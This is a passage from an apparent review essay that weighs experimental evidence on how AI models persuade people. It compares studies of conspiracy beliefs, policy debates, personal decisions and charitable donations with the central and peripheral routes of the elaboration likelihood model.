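### Irrelevant facts would be a better one

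A policy's cost may be a reason to oppose it, but the minister's date of birth is irrelevant. If irrelevant facts made an AI more persuasive, people would have to be responding to something other than the merits. No known AI experiment has varied the relevance of the facts.

Claim counts probably include many such facts. Costello and colleagues classified 24% of the claims in *Just the facts* as statements that do little to settle whether the theory is true. One was that President Kennedy and his killer, Lee Harvey Oswald, were both taken to Parkland Hospital. With little effort, researchers could use these conversations to check whether people who read more claims of this kind changed their beliefs more. The result would be only a correlation, since nobody assigned the claims at random.

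The same work does test quantity. In one version, the researchers told the AI to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. It mostly kept its evidence and cut the friendly remarks. If each claim were worth the 0.30 points estimated in the political experiments, making 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the brief version reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the longer one, with a margin of error from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more.

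This suggests that people respond to the content of the facts more than to their number, which fits the suggestion by Costello and colleagues that the right evidence matters more than a large amount of it. However, eighteen claims may already be enough to impress someone who responds to number. The participants also started out about 80% confident in a conspiracy theory, so people without a firm view might respond differently.

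A fairer test on weakly held claims would copy the 1984 design and vary the number and strength of an AI's claims separately. Some participants would probably respond to the number and others to the content, so the researchers should also assign how much personal stake each participant has in the issue.

### Stakes and delay

Neither study by Hackenburg and colleagues varied whether a policy would affect the participant. But in two of the three 2025 experiments, the researchers asked participants how important each issue was to them and how confident they were in their attitudes, so that some versions of the AI could use the answers. With so many participants, researchers could use those answers to test whether the information prompt has a larger advantage among people who consider an issue important. Rated importance is a looser measure than assigning whether a policy would affect someone,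 because people can consider an issue important solely because of their values.

Follow-up results slightly favour the view that people respond to content. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. When participants in the debater study answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk a lot, but the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had of theirs. If the AI's advantage had rested on a long list of facts that nobody examined, we would expect it to have faded faster. But these follow-ups compared whole conversations, which contain both arguments and cues. A sharper test would check whether the extra 2.3 points from the information prompt last as well as the rest of the effect.

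### Can the text show which route people took?

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) claim to find the central route in AI writing. They generated 6,000 conversations from questions based on Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and everyday puzzles. Language models wrote both sides, and another model labelled up to three persuasive techniques in each AI reply. When the AI was not instructed to persuade, 69% of its replies contained a logical appeal, compared with 23% of popular human comments on the same posts. The human comments used negative emotion and personal testimony more often.

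Poungpeth and colleagues conclude from this that AI persuasion is concentrated along the central route and that human persuasion leans towards the peripheral one. The labels may describe the writing reasonably well, but they cannot support that conclusion because no person took part in the AI conversations, so there were no attitudes to change and no thoughts to examine. The researchers themselves note that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades.

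Testing real readers would not settle the matter either, unless researchers measured how they responded. In an example from the paper, a student with depression asks for help with unfinished assignments, and the AI mentions that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40% in recent years. One student might infer that the university now has a service worth trying. Another might think only that the AI sounds well informed and do what it suggests. Both students received evidence, but only the first used it as evidence. Poungpeth and colleagues attribute the power of scientific evidence partly to the trust it creates, which is closer to how a cue works.

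Emotional writing can persuade people through the central route, too. A warning that a new pension provider might lose people's savings may frighten them, but it is also a good reason to oppose the switch if the risk is real.

The 1981 experiment had already shown that the same text can persuade by different routes. Students with and without a stake in the issue heard the same recordings but responded to them differently.

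## Do results on low-stakes claims carry over to opinions people care about?

An AI that can change minds about an obscure law may do worse against a view someone has held for twenty years. But it may do better on an issue that affects the person's life, if its arguments are good. AI researchers have not randomly assigned people a stake in a policy, so we have to rely on less direct evidence. Some studies compared stronger opinions with weaker ones, some measured opinions again months later, and some asked people to act on what they had heard.

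### Firmer opinions

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate online against another participant or GPT-4. They assigned each person a topic and a side, and gave some opponents six personal details about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation.

The researchers sorted the 30 topics into three groups of ten by strength of opinion. They asked other Americans how much they agreed with each proposition, from 1 to 5, and averaged how far the answers were from the neutral 3. A topic scores 2, the maximum, if half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5, and it scores 0 if everyone answers 3. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives an example from each group: keeping the penny in circulation (low), using animals in research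 (medium) and considering race in college admissions (high).

Across all topics, GPT-4 with participants' personal details was more persuasive than human debaters, raising the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%. For example, if 30% of people would reach a certain level of agreement after debating a human, about 44% would reach it after debating this version of GPT-4. The advantage was statistically significant for low- and medium-strength topics. For high-strength topics, the odds were 64% higher, but the margin of error ran from 15% lower to 216% higher, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

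GPT-4 without personal details had no clear advantage over humans in any of the groups. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) also withdrew their claim that giving GPT-4 these details made it significantly more persuasive. The corrected p-value for this difference is 0.07.

These results don't establish that GPT-4 loses its advantage when opinions are strong. In each group of topics, only 50 people debated a version of GPT-4 that had their personal details, compared with 100 in ordinary human debates. Judging by the margin of error, the researchers could reliably detect only increases in the odds of about 155% or more. If the true increase were 81% for every topic, they would have had roughly a 43% chance of detecting it in any one group. Their preregistered analysis, which left out the human debaters who had their opponents' personal details, found a significant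 advantage in all three groups.

The comparison with humans is another limitation, because if strong opinions are harder for anyone to change, GPT-4 and the human debaters could both become less effective while GPT-4 kept the same relative advantage. Participants also had to argue for their assigned side, which may have helped to persuade them of it. In the earlier version, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position on the five-point scale, while those who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal details moved 0.14 points towards GPT-4's position.

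Distance from neutral is also an imperfect measure of how firmly someone holds a view, since a person may strongly agree that the penny should stay without having thought much about it. In the earlier version, the three groups of topics matched participants' own answers poorly and hardly predicted who would change their rating. Knowledge was a better predictor. The odds that a participant's rating would change in either direction were 73% lower for each extra point of average knowledge about the topic, on a five-point scale. Part of this difference may be due to random variation in weak opinions.

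Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 participants about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, topics on which many Americans have firm views. In most cases, participants talked to a model for three minutes before saying whether they supported or opposed the proposal. Models told to argue for one side moved answers towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than models left to talk naturally, which had no detectable effect.

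AI can change people's answers on contested issues, but the people who changed may not have held firm opinions. A support-or-oppose answer changes only when someone switches sides, which is easiest for people who are nearly undecided. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded participants' positions only after the conversation, so they could not compare people who started with firm opinions to those who started with weak ones.

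Aldahoul and colleagues did test whether five other characteristics changed the effect: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics and the variety of news people followed. None made a significant difference once they adjusted for the number of tests. Interest in politics seemed to weaken persuasion by models that argued for a side and strengthen it for models that did not, but they reasonably treat this pattern as noise. Neither interest in politics nor news habits would be a good substitute for opinion strength, because someone who avoids the news can still have firm views about guns.

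A sixth characteristic, party, did make a difference. Persuasion was 6.1 points weaker when a model argued against the participant's own party. The researchers had expected people to move about equally whether or not the model argued against their party, and their pilot had leaned in the opposite direction, so they want to see the result repeated before relying on it. The result does fit the older finding that people resist messages that conflict with their values. A lack of room to move doesn't easily explain it, because people who already agree with a model have less room to move than those who disagree.

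In the debater study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The smaller lead does not show that AI moved more knowledgeable people less, because the lead also depends on how far humans moved them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI moves less knowledgeable people by 14 points and humans move them by 7. Among more knowledgeable people, the lead would be 5.4 if AI's effect fell to 12 points and humans' effect to 6.6, but also if AI's effect stayed at 14 and humans' effect rose to 8.6.

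AI's lead was also larger among people who began with less support for the policy (8.7 points, versus 3.7 among those with more support), although people who already agree can't move much further. Of those who initially opposed the position they were assigned, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups. Initial disagreement was not a great barrier on these ten British policies, but people can oppose a policy when they first see it and still give up that view easily.

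### Participants' own decisions

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on decisions that mattered to the participants. In one part of the study, 106 people each described a real decision in their lives, which another model turned into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." GPT-5 then argued against the choice each person was leaning toward. Another 32 people discussed general topics, such as whether social media makes people stupid.

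GPT-5 changed people's ratings of both personal decisions and general topics significantly more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did. This is evidence that having a real stake doesn't make people immune to persuasion. However, the control group seems to have had only nine members, and they rated general topics, so it could not show how often ratings of personal decisions change without any persuasion. Someone who is torn about leaving a job, for example, may give a different answer ten minutes later.

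People facing such a decision often have a lot at stake but no firm opinion. Going by the classic experiments, the quality of the arguments should matter most to them. Moore and colleagues showed that people with a stake can be persuaded, but they did not vary argument quality, so their study doesn't show whether arguments or cues persuaded these people.

### How long do the changes last?

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes formed through the central route will last longer, resist opposing messages better and guide behaviour more. In the pension example, an employee who has worked out how much the lower fees would save her can remember her reasons and use them to answer a colleague who objects. An employee who relied on the professor's signature has few reasons left for his view once he forgets who signed.

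Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty tested the first two predictions in two experiments published in 1992. They compared people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, with people who had a low need for it. The change in attitudes lasted longer among those who enjoyed thinking, and in the second experiment it also held up better against an opposing message. Both groups had initially changed their attitudes by similar amounts, so these differences can't be due to one group having been more persuaded at first. But the researchers did not assign people a need for cognition, and those who enjoy thinking may differ in other ways, such as how much they already know.

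In a master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, Lindenberger (2025) tried to vary directly how much participants thought. Participants read a message supporting their existing view and later one opposing it. Some were given instructions and tasks meant to make them think harder about the first message. Neither of the two experiments found clear differences in how well people resisted the second message. These results don't support the prediction, but they are only weak evidence against it because, as Lindenberger suggests, the tasks may have been too weak.

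AI researchers have measured how long changes last but have rarely tested how well they resist attack. The table shows how much of the effect remained in three studies:

| Study | Opinions | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political positions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories that participants believed | 2 months | Nearly all |
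| Hackenburg and colleagues, debater study: AI | British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Same study: human persuaders | British policies | 5–10 months | 5% |

In the debater study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The later human effect could easily have been zero. Hackenburg and colleagues, who cite Haugtvedt and Petty, saw no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, which they might have expected if its rapid messages had left people less time to think.

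The difference between 14% and 5% is less certain than it looks. The margin of error for AI's later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of its original effect. For humans it runs from below zero to 1.9 points, and its upper end is also about 26% of their original effect. AI's effect could therefore have faded somewhat faster than the humans' effect, or much more slowly.

The effects seem to have shrunk fastest at first. If 40% of an effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at the same rate, only about 1% would remain after five months. Much more remained in the debater study, although it used different models and policies. Perhaps the part of the change that rested on cues disappeared quickly and the part that rested on arguments lasted. But people also forget most things quickly at first and more slowly later, so this pattern could appear even if everyone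 had been persuaded by the same route.

An effect that rests on a cue can also last for weeks. In the meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, a credible source kept nearly half of its advantage after about two weeks among people with no prior attitude and little knowledge. The 36% to 42% of the effect that remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o therefore doesn't clearly rule out a cue as the explanation.

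Whether a new opinion lasts also depends on what people hear after the experiment. Someone persuaded to support an obscure law may not hear of it again until the follow-up survey, so nothing challenges the new opinion. Someone persuaded about immigration will soon hear the other side, and may change her mind again even if she thought carefully about the AI's arguments. Lasting change is therefore some evidence of the central route, and fading is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. Researchers did not arrange for participants to hear an opposing message in any of the follow-ups in the table. Doing so would test the prediction about resistance and make results for different topics easier to compare.

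The conspiracy study is the best evidence that AI can have lasting effects on opinions people already hold. The result may not extend to opinions tied to values, because a person can be confident that the moon landing was faked without that belief being very important in her life.

Opinions can also shift back within a single conversation. Moore and colleagues asked people to rate their opinion again after every message. Of the 84 people whose ratings they analysed for patterns, 44 barely moved, while the other 40 moved a lot early on and then part of the way back. The average effect may therefore describe few individuals, and a rating taken midway may exaggerate how much someone will have changed by the end.

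### Votes and donations

Voters' choice of a national leader is a harder test of persuasion than their opinion of an unfamiliar policy, because many voters have settled loyalties. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that conversations with an AI could shift voters' preferences between candidates. AI persuasion is therefore not limited to matters people have hardly considered. But undecided voters could account for much of the average shift, so it doesn't show that committed supporters changed sides. Stated preferences may also change again before election day.

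In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested behaviour with real money. The 2,888 participants first talked to an AI, to a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. Each person could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity.

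Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. People who talked to the AI were only 6 percentage points more likely to give than those who talked to a fundraiser, but those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

Participants could lose at most £1, though, and few people firmly object to helping children. The experiment is therefore better evidence about getting people to act on goodwill than about changing their convictions. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

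The results on behaviour also don't fit well with the idea that AI persuades mainly through the central route. The AI in the donation experiment used concrete facts about what a gift could achieve, which is consistent with that route. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that in their earlier work on petitions and donations, AI's effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated. Conversations with a lot of information changed attitudes most but were less effective at getting people to take political action. If those conversations had produced attitudes based on careful thought, we would expect those attitudes to influence behaviour more. However, people may have agreed with a petition but thought that signing it would achieve nothing, in which case we can infer little about the route from these results.

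### Two ways a low-stakes test can mislead

A test on weakly held claims can overstate how much an AI would change an opinion tied to someone's values. The participant has no position to defend, has heard few counterarguments and loses nothing by agreeing. A committed opponent of capital punishment has objections ready, and changing her mind might mean rethinking other beliefs or disagreeing with her friends.

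A test on low-stakes claims can understate how much strong arguments would persuade someone with a stake in the issue. A participant who doesn't care about pension fees may skim an excellent explanation of them, while an employee whose retirement income depends on the fees may follow it closely and be convinced. If the arguments are weak, the test can overstate their effect on her, because she is more likely to notice their faults. She also has a reason to check the figures, and an AI that gets many facts wrong could lose its influence when she does.

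To see how large these errors might be, suppose an AI raises support by 0.40 standard deviations in a low-stakes test. If the averages in Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis applied to AI, its effect on people with a stake would be about 0.71 with strong arguments and 0.14 with weak ones. On people whose values were involved, even strong arguments would have an effect of about 0.12. But with only the studies from outside the Ohio State group, the effects on people with a stake would be 0.54 with strong arguments and 0.41 with weak ones. The correction for a stake could be large or small, and researchers would need new experiments to choose between these estimates.

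A low-stakes test could also rank persuaders in the wrong order. In the 1981 exam experiment, among students who would never face the exam, an expert source with weak arguments was more persuasive than a non-expert with strong ones, by 0.37 standard deviations. Among students who might have to take it, the non-expert was more persuasive, by 0.99 standard deviations. The groups were small, but the model predicts this reversal. A developer that compared two AI systems only on low-stakes claims could misjudge which would be more persuasive about a pension or a medical treatment.
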